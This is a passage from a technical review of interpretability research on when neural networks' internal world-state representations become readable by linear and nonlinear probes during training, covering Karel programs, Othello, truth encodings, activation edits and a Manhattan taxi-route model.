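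The follow-up identifies another flaw. The model's input included the final grids, which came from running programs with the original meanings. These grids contain clues to the original states, especially near the end of a program, but are less useful for predicting the altered states. A probe could use these clues even if the model had only copied them into its activations.

In an experiment in the first paper, Jin and Rinard replaced all the final grids with empty ones and had the model read existing programs. For the current state, the flip drop shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points for the three probes, while the adversarial drop was still 7.0, 12.2 and 12.5 points. For the state one instruction earlier, the two-layer MLP scored 82.5% with the original meanings and 82.4% with the flipped ones, so its high score alone is not evidence that the model had worked out the robot's state. However,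 the model had never seen empty final grids in training, which may have disrupted its normal computation.

### A better-matched control

For the follow-up, Jin and Rinard trained another 350-million-weight model and changed the control in two ways. First, they probed the model on randomly chosen programs and replaced the final grid with a copy of the starting one, which removed the clues. Second, they rotated the meanings of only three instructions, so that "turn right" meant "turn left", "turn left" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn right". The marker instructions kept their meanings, so the altered language was no harder than the original.

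They also worked out when such a control is valid. Let A(m, p) be the probe's accuracy when the model has learned from programs with meanings m and the probe predicts states under meanings p. Write O for the original meanings and N for the new ones. The model's contribution is the accuracy that would be lost if it had learned from programs with the new meanings instead:

contribution = A(O, O) − A(N, O)

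Measuring this would require training a second model. The control needs only a second probe:

measured drop = A(O, O) − A(O, N)

If A(O, N) is at least as large as A(N, O), the measured drop can't be larger than the model's contribution, so a positive drop means the model contributed something. The proof also covers the case where the two languages swap roles, provided that A(N, N) is at least as large as A(O, O). Jin and Rinard argue that both conditions hold for their new meanings because the two languages differ only in which name goes with which action.

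With this control, all three probes had positive corrected scores by the end of training. The table gives approximate figures for the two nonlinear probes. Only states after 6 to 10 instructions appeared as final grids during training.

| States | Probe | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 instructions | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 |
| After 6–10 instructions | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 |
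| After 1–5 or 11–15 instructions | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 instructions | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 |

The states the model hadn't seen had higher uncorrected scores but lower corrected scores. A curve of uncorrected scores could therefore show two onsets in the wrong order.

In both groups, the two-layer MLP had the highest corrected score, followed by the one-layer MLP and then the linear probe. This reverses the pattern in the flip drops and is the best evidence from either study that the nonlinear probes' advantage partly reflects something the model learned. It doesn't show whether the model stored a finished state in a nonlinear form or the probe did the last step of the calculation.

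Jin and Rinard also tried swapping only left and right in the new setting. The corrected scores were noise around zero, which they attribute to the similarity between the original and reflected paths. Swapping "move" and "turn left" gave nearly the same results as the three-way rotation. A score of zero under one control therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing, and an onset estimated from the left-right swap could be too late.

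### Averaged layers and a single domain

Both studies averaged the activations over the model's layers before probing. A linear probe on the average has to use the same weights for every layer:

w · (average of the layers) = the average of w · (each layer)

If the model represents which way the robot is facing along different activation directions in different layers, or only in a few layers, averaging across layers can blur the signal. A linear probe on the best single layer might reach 75% even if a probe on the average doesn't. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), probes decoded properties of the current program from two much more practical coding models, and did best in the middle layers. The two models also differed in how linearly decodable these properties were, so the size of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in the Karel model may not carry over to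 other models.

The timing may not hold for other models either. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studied a model trained on routes through Manhattan. In one run, the model represented the legal moves and the direction of the destination before it represented its exact position. Averaging these abilities into one score, as semantic content does, would have hidden the order. Model size may matter too. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether linear probes could tell which task a prompt had assigned to each of several people or things. In the Pythia family of language models, accuracy rose during training and ended above the baseline at 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, but not at 160 or 410 million.

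*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) also keeps programs the same and changes what they mean, but it gives language models the new rules and tests whether the models reason from those rules. It measures the models' answers instead of probing their activations, so it isn't a replication of the Karel result.

In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin acknowledged that the Karel language was very simple and the model relatively small, and Rinard said the experiments were not designed to show whether the model uses its representation of the robot's state to solve the task.

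## Can a representation become linear during training?

Several studies have found properties that become linearly readable only well into training. Linearization, a change from a nonlinear form to a linear one, would produce this result. But most of these studies fitted only linear probes, so their networks may not have computed the properties in any form before then.

### What linearization would look like

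Lee and colleagues separate three questions about a property: whether the activations contain it, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A property linearizes when the activations still contain it but a simpler decoder becomes enough to extract it. To detect this, a researcher would find the smallest probe that reaches a given accuracy at each checkpoint, keeping the labels, layer and controls fixed. If the network linearizes the property, this probe might shrink from 64 hidden units to 8 and then to none.

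Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this kind of sweep on one trained robot model. Repeating it at every checkpoint would show whether the required probe capacity falls during training.

Linearizing a representation can make it easier for later layers to use. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so any later layer can read a property that lies along one direction. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that a deep network can have high training accuracy even when the linear structure in its final layer is poor.

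### A toy model

Suppose that a and b are each +1 or −1, as in the Othello example, and the probe has to predict their product. The activations are three numbers:

(a, b, λab)

The first two carry very little noise, and the third carries noise with a standard deviation of 1. The value of λ measures how strongly the network writes out the product itself. It starts at 0 and grows during training.

A nonlinear probe can multiply a and b at every checkpoint. A linear probe has to rely on the third number, because no weighted sum of a and b gives their product. The linear probe is right unless the noise changes the third number's sign, which happens less often as λ grows.

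| λ | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Smallest probe with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 100% | two hidden units |
| 0.5 | 69% | about 100% | two hidden units |
| 1 | 84% | about 100% | two hidden units |
| 2 | 98% | about 100% | linear |

The 50% figure assumes a probe trained with cross-entropy loss, because one chosen only for its accuracy could reach 75%, as in the Othello example. The trained linear probe's onset comes at λ = 0.67 if the criterion is 75% accuracy and at λ = 1.64 if it is 95%. Reducing the noise on the third number would have the same effect as increasing λ, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of λ to the noise.

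Two different training histories could produce the signature of linearization in the last column. The network might have computed a hidden fact s early on and stored it in scrambled form, as a sign a that varies from input to input and a second sign b = s × a. The product ab then equals s, because a × a is always 1. In that case, when λ rises, the network is adding an unscrambled copy of s, which it had already computed. Alternatively, a and b might be simple facts copied from the input, which the nonlinear probe multiplies to get s but the network doesn't combine until λ starts to rise.

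The activations are identical in both histories, so probing them cannot distinguish the two histories. The histories differ in how hard b is to obtain from the input. If the same nonlinear probe does just as well on a random network or on a simple summary of the input, its early success is not evidence that the network had computed s.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) made measurements similar to those in the first and last rows of the table. It tested whether eight pretrained language models represent certain geometric relations, using macro-F1, a score on which guessing gives 0.125. A linear classifier trained on the raw numbers describing each problem scored 0.372, and a nonlinear classifier made of decision trees scored about 0.70. Linear probes on the models' activations scored between 0.678 and 0.720, and 0.174 to 0.220 less when the models had random weights. Pretraining therefore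 lets a linear probe recover about as much from the activations as a nonlinear classifier can from the input. The paper made this comparison without intermediate checkpoints, so it gives no onset times, and its results are equally consistent with a network that computes the relations and one that unscrambles them.

λ may also stay small in real networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, accounts for more of the variation in a network's activations than a harder one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. *Representation biases* (2025) offers a partial explanation. The natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a network can compute XOR with several different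 sets of boundaries. A linear probe with a high threshold could therefore give a late onset for a product that the network had computed much earlier.

### A network that learns to detect false statements

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a late linear onset. It studies a very small transformer trained on four-token sequences, each made up of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Each subject and the attribute after it stand for a pair such as "the capital city of France" and "Paris". Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the other 1%.

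Because the two statements are true or false together, a network can improve its prediction of the second attribute by checking the first. If the first is wrong, the network should spread its probability over all the attributes instead of betting on the correct one. With a large number of attributes, and a proportion ρ of true sequences, the check reduces the loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

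This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in news articles, where two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

The main network had one single-head attention layer and no MLP. Normalization after the attention layer rescaled each vector to a standard length. The network had to learn 512 subjects and 512 attributes. During training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, a type of linear probe, to tell true sequences from false ones, using equal numbers of each. They averaged the results over five runs.

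The network memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, and then gave the correct attribute in over 99% of true sequences. At that stage it was just as confident about the second attribute in false sequences. The linear probe abruptly began to separate true sequences from false ones after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. This linear onset came later when 99.9% of the sequences were true, and never came when all of them were true. At 99.9%, telling true sequences from false ones is worth only 0.01 bits, so the network has less to gain from learning to do it.

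### How the network compares two attributes

To explain the delay, Ravfogel and colleagues studied an even simpler network, trained on sequences about 20 subjects and 20 attributes, with 80% of the sequences true. Each token had its own coordinate in the input and another in the output, and the attention head always averaged the tokens so far with equal weights. Training changed only the value matrix, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream for each token it reads.

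The trained matrix had a clear block structure. For France and Paris, it amounts to this, where α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers:

France → −α₁ France(in) + β₁ Paris(out)

Paris → α₂ France(in) − β₂ Paris(out)

The block that turns France into Paris(out) stores the fact, and it formed first. The two blocks with minus signs formed later, and the block that turns Paris back into France(in) formed last.

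If all four numbers are 1, the two lines cancel exactly when the sequence pairs France with Paris. If it pairs France with Rome, the sum is

−France(in) + Paris(out) + Italy(in) − Rome(out)

These four terms lie along different coordinates, so they don't cancel, and the squared length is 4. For other values of the α and β coefficients, the squared length is larger for a false pair than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. The vector's length therefore indicates whether the attribute stored in the network matches the one in the input.

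### Before and after normalization

A linear probe can't read this result before normalization. Swapping the attributes of two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, gives two false ones, France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Before normalization, each pair's activation vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for the two true pairs therefore have the same sum as the vectors for the two false pairs, and so do a linear probe's scores. This means the probe can't score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

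Normalization changes this because it divides the vector by its length. With all four numbers set to 1, the vector at the first attribute consists of the attribute's own embedding and a position marker, each of length 1, plus half of the sum above, because attention averages over two tokens. Its squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one, assuming the attention head's contributions from the position markers cancel. Normalization therefore shrinks the position marker from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a false one, so a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones with a threshold of 0.64.

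For a value matrix with the block structure above, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear separator exists without normalization, and that one exists with normalization as long as 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero. The 512-fact network matched the theorem, even though it learned its own embeddings and attention. Linear probes did no better than a constant guess on its representations before normalization, but succeeded after normalization.

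The linear onset therefore depends on where the researcher reads the activations. A linear probe first succeeds at about 7,500 batches if it reads them after normalization, but it never succeeds if it reads them before. A nonlinear probe could succeed in both places, because the vector's squared length is a sum of squares, which a hidden layer can approximate. A researcher who read only the vector before normalization would find a permanent gap between the two probes, even though normalization removes it.

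It also matters which token is probed. The 512-fact network needed to detect false sequences only at the second subject, where it predicts the second attribute. In four of five runs, a three-layer version detected them at the first attribute and copied the result to the second subject in the next layer.

### What a nonlinear probe might have found earlier

Between 1,000 and 7,500 batches, a nonlinear probe might have succeeded where the linear one failed. The network could already recall each subject's attribute. If the activations contained both the recalled attribute and the one in the sequence, a nonlinear probe could check whether they matched, perhaps with one hidden unit for each attribute. It would then succeed several thousand batches before the linear probe. This would look like linearization, but the nonlinear probe would be making a comparison that the network had not yet learned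 to make.

If the activations identify the subject and the attribute, a probe with 512 hidden units could learn the facts itself instead of reading them from the network. One unit could respond only to France paired with Paris, another only to Italy paired with Rome, and so on. If the researcher trained and tested this probe on the same facts, its onset could be step 0, before the network had learned any of them.

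Testing the probe on held-out subjects would expose a table of this kind. A researcher would fit the probe on statements about half of the subjects and test it on the rest, since a table of facts about France and Italy is no help with Peru. But if each attribute belongs to only one subject, as in the 20-subject network, the held-out subjects' attributes would never appear in a true statement while the probe was training. A probe that compares attributes one at a time would then fail too, even if the network recalled them all. Facts with shared attributes avoid this problem, because a probe could learn to recognize a match on "French" from some people who speak French and then be tested on others.

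Ravfogel and colleagues don't report a nonlinear probe or a test on held-out subjects, so the nonlinear onset in this network is unknown. However, the value matrix shows that the network added the parts needed for the comparison after it had stored the facts. This suggests that the linear onset was late because the network computed truth late, rather than because it linearized an earlier representation of it.

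### The same measurements in language models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary English statements and small transformers with MLPs, training on one type of fact at a time. Memorization again came before the linear truth signal. In a one-layer model, the probe's accuracy rose early, dipped and rose again, so if onset is defined as the first time accuracy crosses a low threshold, it could fall in the early peak.

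The two phases were much less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, a language model trained on a broad collection of text. The researchers gave it groups of four statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a linear probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones.

| Training step | Facts recalled | Linear probe's AUROC |
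|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Both curves reach half of their final rise between steps 5,000 and 10,000, measuring recall from 0% and AUROC from 0.5. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because training keeps introducing new facts. They found no evidence that normalization made truth linearly readable in Pythia. The signal built up gradually over many layers, so larger models may use a different mechanism from the small network.

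### How often a fact appears

As a model trains on new facts, when its representation of each one becomes linear may depend on how often that fact appears in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 25 types of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive.

They didn't train probes. For each type of fact, they approximated the model's own computation with a single linear map,

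o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject in a middle layer and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer. They calculated W and b from the slopes of the model's computation at eight examples. They then used the map to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. If the edits worked more than 90% of the time, they counted the relation as almost perfectly linear.

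Relations reached this level once their subjects and answers had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. For the two OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues counted these appearances in the training batches and tested eight checkpoints. The threshold was the same early and late in training, and some common relations had passed it by the first checkpoint.

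Onset may therefore be better measured by the number of times a pair has appeared than by the training step. A pair that appears once every 10 steps reaches 1,000 appearances after 10,000 steps, while one that appears once every 200 steps takes 200,000. This difference alone could give two properties very different linear onsets, even if the network represents them in the same way.

One relation looks more like a nonlinear representation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the linear edits worked only 44% of the time. These stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model has the information, but no single linear map describes how it retrieves it. The reverse also happened at one point during training, when edits worked 65% of the time for the countries that foods come from, while the model's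 accuracy was only 42%. Such differences generally shrank with training. But Merullo and colleagues didn't fit nonlinear probes, and the model's accuracy is a poor substitute because it also depends on whether the model can use the information in its answer.

### How concept directions line up

A linear probe can succeed even if a network doesn't store a concept along one consistent direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a wide enough layer of random nonlinear features makes almost any smooth property linearly readable, even if most of the variation in the activations is unrelated to that property. The paper recommends extra tests, such as checking whether a probe fitted under one condition still works under another.

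Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, developed a theory of how this ability to transfer changes during training. In their example, objects are either squares or circles and either red or blue. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives one direction for shape, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. Yang and colleagues call the cosine similarity α between the two directions "abstraction".

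Suppose a linear probe learns shape from red objects only. On blue ones, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−kα)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how far apart the blue squares and circles are, relative to the noise. With k = 2, the probe's accuracy on blue objects is 50% when α is 0, 84% when α is 0.5 and 98% when α is 1. A probe trained on both colours could do well much earlier, since it can combine two directions that don't line up. The linear onset therefore also depends on whether the researcher tests for transfer.

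What keeps the two directions apart is the product of shape and colour. If ν is the strength of this product in the activations divided by the strength of shape, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The product ab, which was the probe's target earlier, interferes with the probe here. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues solved for α throughout training and found that ν ends at √(νₓνᵧ), where νₓ and νᵧ are the same ratio for the inputs and the training targets. If the targets give shape and colour separately, νᵧ is 0, so ν ends at 0 and the directions become perfectly aligned.

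Depth also matters. In a linear network with L hidden layers, the final alignment in the last one satisfies

arctanh α = (arctanh αₓ + L arctanh αᵧ) / (L + 1)

where αₓ and αᵧ are the alignments in the inputs and the targets. If these are 0.2 and 0.8, one hidden layer gives a final alignment of 0.57 and five give 0.74. The initial weights don't affect the end point, but they do affect the path. With small initial weights, α can rise almost to 1, stay there for a long time and only then fall to its final value. A probe that transfers well in the middle of training may therefore transfer less well at the end.

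Experiments with image networks agreed with the predictions about depth and initial weights. The theory also covers very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Yang and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of nonlinearity, including leaky ReLU, the directions are never better aligned after the nonlinearity than before it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, by removing the nonlinearity from one MLP. For each of 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, they measured how well the directions from words to their translations aligned. Removing the nonlinearity improved the alignment for all 18 pairs, but linear probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

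The exact solutions don't describe linearization in the toy model's sense. Each activation in a linear network is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe on the hidden layer can't extract anything that a linear probe on the inputs couldn't. Training only changes how well the directions line up. The paper's main experiments, including those on nonlinear networks, use only linear probes.

### Hidden symbols in an artificial grammar

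A grammar is closer to a board game, because its hidden structure is a world state that the researcher can calculate exactly. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses sentences generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, and the bottom level is the sentence. Transformers with 6 or 12 layers learned to predict the last token from the others without seeing the hidden symbols.

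The loss fell in stages, with a plateau at each one. Parley calculated how high each plateau should be if the network used only certain parts of the grammar. At first, the network uses the two previous tokens but can't tell whether the last token completes a group of two or three. Parley's approximate formula for this loss, with v symbols per level and a fraction f of possible combinations allowed, is

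log₂(vf) + (1 − f)

in bits. For the grammar in the experiments, v = 8 and f = 1/4, which gives 1.75 bits. Once the network can recognize groups of three, the expected loss is about 1 bit, and later stages use symbols from higher in the tree.

Parley fitted linear probes for three hidden symbols at one checkpoint from each of four stages. Each symbol became readable at the stage where reducing the loss further required it. The checkpoints were at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, so the result shows the order of the onsets but only roughly when they occurred.

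The study used no nonlinear probes, and Parley notes that it didn't examine how the network encodes the symbols. While the loss stays on a plateau at the level expected without a given symbol, the network isn't using that symbol to improve its predictions. If a nonlinear probe had detected the symbol during that plateau, either the network would have been representing the symbol without using it, or the probe would have computed it from simpler information.

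### Both kinds of probe throughout training

A short search found only one study besides Jin and Rinard's work on Karel programs that followed both linear and nonlinear probes through training, and it concerned image classes instead of a world state. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. They tested how well probes could recover the correct classes from the activations, before training and then every 2 to 10 passes through the data.

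Their nonlinear probe finds the main directions p₁ to pₖ of each class's activations and picks the class with the highest value of

(x · p₁)² + … + (x · pₖ)²

The linear probe uses a single direction v for each class and picks the class with the highest x · v. If the networks had made the classes linear during training, the nonlinear probe should have done better at first and the linear probe should have caught up. This was not the general pattern. The linear probe did better in many layers, and the nonlinear probe did better in others. In ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, the nonlinear probe did much better in the two earliest layers. In ResNet-18's later layers, the linear probe did better late in training if many of the labels were wrong.

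These differences are hard to interpret because the nonlinear probe contains only squared terms, so it can't reproduce the linear probe and the nesting argument doesn't apply. A standard logistic regression also usually did worse than Ketha and Ramaswamy's linear probe, even though both are linear, perhaps because the regression gave more weight to fitting the wrong labels. A test for linearization needs probes that differ only in capacity, such as MLPs with increasing numbers of hidden units, all trained the same way.

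Detecting a nonlinear stage also requires early checkpoints. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) fitted linear probes for 164 distinctions in a language model and found a median accuracy of 65.3% before training and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens. If any of these distinctions passed through a nonlinear stage, that stage was almost over by the first trained checkpoint.

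## When does the model start to use the state?

A probe's onset shows when information about the world state becomes readable, but the network's output may not yet depend on that information. To test this, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes to match the edited state. Few studies have tracked such edits, or compared probes with behaviour, throughout training, and they differ on whether probes improve first. In a model of taxi routes, edits to the taxi's position kept becoming more reliable long after a linear decoder could read that position. In a program that plays the board game Hex, play improved before the accuracy of linear probes did.

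### Readable but unused

Suppose some information lies along a direction w in the residual stream, and Mw = 0 for every matrix M in the model that reads the stream. Ignoring normalization, changing the stream along w has no effect on the output. A probe has its own weights, so it can still read the information.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition.

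An intervention can test whether the model uses the state. In Othello, suppose Black has opened at C4, which turned D4 black. White can now play C3, C5 or E3. If D4 were white instead, C3 would be illegal, and White could play B4, C5, D6, E3 or F4. A researcher can edit the activations so that a probe reads D4 as white, let the model finish running, and compare its predictions with the legal moves for the altered board. The input moves stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

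### Editing the Othello board

Li and colleagues made such edits through their nonlinear probe. They kept the probe's weights fixed and changed the activations x by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's cross-entropy loss when the target is the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The edits worked best when they began at the fourth layer and continued through every later layer. After an edit to a single layer, later layers can still bring in information about the original board from unedited activations.

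The tests covered 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't. If the altered board had five legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the network's top five predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed. The average was 0.12 errors for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move in the top five displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means at least 94% of the cases had no errors. The impossible boards are the stricter test, since the network can't have learned its predictions for them from games in its training data.

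Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αw

Here w is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square.

| Edit | No edit | Through the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two editing methods changed disc colours about equally well, so the success of the nonlinear edit isn't evidence that the network's code is nonlinear. The product explanation of the probing gap suggests why both can work. Colour is the product ab, where a is the disc's owner and b is the player to move, so its slope with respect to a is b. A gradient step that makes the disc "blacker" therefore pushes it towards "mine" when Black is to move and towards "yours" when White is. The step can follow the network's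 linear mine–yours direction even though the probe's labels are black and white. The slope with respect to b is a, so the step also shifts the network's representation of whose turn it is. This side effect must have been small, because a network that represented the wrong player as being to move would have predicted many illegal moves.

The network doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions often became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Edits to the board representation still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the network probably combines the board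 with some simpler method. During training, a simpler method could also produce legal moves before the network uses the full board at all.

Both papers edited finished networks, so neither dates the start of use.

### When a nonlinear edit is too powerful

A flexible enough edit can produce the expected output from any network, just as a flexible enough probe can read any state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for a common type of intervention that uses an alignment map φ. The map turns an activation vector into a new list of numbers and can also be reversed. A researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, applies φ to both activation vectors, and copies a few chosen numbers from the source list into the base list. Reversing φ gives the edited activations:

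edited activations = φ⁻¹(base list with some entries from the source list)

The researcher trains φ so that the network's output after the edit matches what a proposed algorithm would give. In the proof, each input has its own activation vector, and each possible output has an activation vector that produces it. An unrestricted φ can therefore learn to map each edited list to an activation vector that produces the right answer, in which case φ performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

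The experiments used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the recipient is Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other one. Swapping the result of the first step between two sentences should change the predicted name.

The language model Pythia-410M began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues fitted alignment maps to its checkpoints:

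- Nonlinear maps with eight layers were almost perfect at every checkpoint, even when the network had random weights.
- Maps with four layers did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000.
- Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training.
- Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

As training went on, simpler maps could therefore reach a given score. This resembles the signature of linearization described earlier. But the most complex maps also worked on a random network, so their early success isn't evidence that the model began with a nonlinear code and later simplified it. Sutter and colleagues found the slow rise in the linear maps' scores more convincing but couldn't justify that preference formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they learned part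 of the task.

This objection applies less directly to the Othello edits, because Li and colleagues trained their probe only to predict the board, not to make the edited network produce particular moves. They did choose the starting layer by its results, but this left them far less freedom than training a whole map on the desired outputs would have.

Testing an edit on new kinds of input partly answers the objection. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map mostly failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, which is more likely if the map follows how the network itself encodes information. This suggests that, when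 dating the onset of use, an edit should count as successful only if it also works on inputs unlike those used to fit it.

### Linear edits can mislead too

Restricting edits to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" from the number of the subject. Suppose the model outputs "is" when one activation, n, is negative and "are" when n is positive. Another activation, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but doesn't affect the output. Both words are singular, so let n be −0.5 for each.

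A researcher could now edit the activations along a direction halfway between g and n. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man changes n to

−0.5 + (1 − (−1)) / 2 = +0.5

The model switches from "is" to "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is singular or plural. The edit connected information the model doesn't use to a direction that changes its output.

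Sutter and colleagues found such a connection in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. An edit could apparently remove the carried 1 from a sum, so that 27 + 64 gave 81 instead of 91. But when they deleted the two dimensions the edit relied on, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needed the two dimensions used by the edit for addition, although other parts of the network may have compensated.

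In a checkpoint study, a connection of this kind could make the model appear to use the state earlier than it does. Deleting the state information at each checkpoint, as well as editing it, would help reveal this error.

### Moving a taxi on an internal map

*World Modeling in Transformers* compared readable and usable information in models trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". The world state is the taxi's current intersection, one of about 4,500, which the model has to infer from the origin and the moves.

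For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. This difference of means gives one direction u per intersection. In the largest model, choosing the intersection with the nearest average identified the taxi's position with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for the best ordinary linear probe they trained. Choosing the nearest average is also a linear method, because it is equivalent to comparing one weighted sum per intersection.

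To test use, they picked two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations x once, in layer 11:

x′ = x + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

The edit counted as successful if the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. This happened in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. Edits along the linear probes' directions succeeded in at most 59% of cases.

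An accurate probe can give a poor direction for editing. One likely reason is that its weights also cancel noise. Suppose the state s is +1 or −1, and two activations are s + e and e, where e is unrelated to s. Subtracting the second from the first gives s exactly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). But on average, only the first activation differs between s = +1 and s = −1, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). An edit along the probe's direction also changes the second activation, which later layers may use for something else.

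Results from a smaller model, trained on shortest routes, fit this explanation. Its probe directions were more accurate than differences of means for reading the position (92.3% compared with 53.9%), but less successful for editing it (20.5% compared with 35.5%). The measured time at which a model starts to use the state can therefore depend on which direction the researcher chooses, even when all the candidates are linear.

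### Readability and use during the taxi model's training

The paper also followed one training run of a narrower model for 300,000 steps and measured it at twelve checkpoints, some of which are shown in the table. The second and third columns give the share of intersections that the decoder recognized with at least 50% and 90% accuracy, respectively. The fourth gives the share of intersections for which edits worked in more than half of the test cases, and the fifth gives the share whose direction favoured exactly the legal moves there. The last column gives the share of long test rides without an illegal move.

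| Training step | Read, 50% accuracy | Read, 90% accuracy | Edits usually work | Legal moves correct | Legal rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 20.4% | 3.8% | 26.5% | 38.6% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 86.8% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 80.4% | 21.8% | 50.3% | 98.0% | not measured |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 71.1% | 53.1% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 100% | 97.6% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 87.0% |
| 200,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 82.6% | 98.9% | not measured |
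| 300,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

The model represented the legal moves and the direction to the destination before it represented the exact intersection. The intersections fall into only 104 groups with the same legal moves, so identifying the group takes at most log₂104 ≈ 6.7 bits, while identifying the intersection takes up to 12.1 bits. A model that has learned the groups can avoid illegal moves before it can tell apart the intersections within a group. The error in the direction to the destination, which would be 90° by chance, had fallen to 24.6° by step 1,500 and ended at 18.3°.

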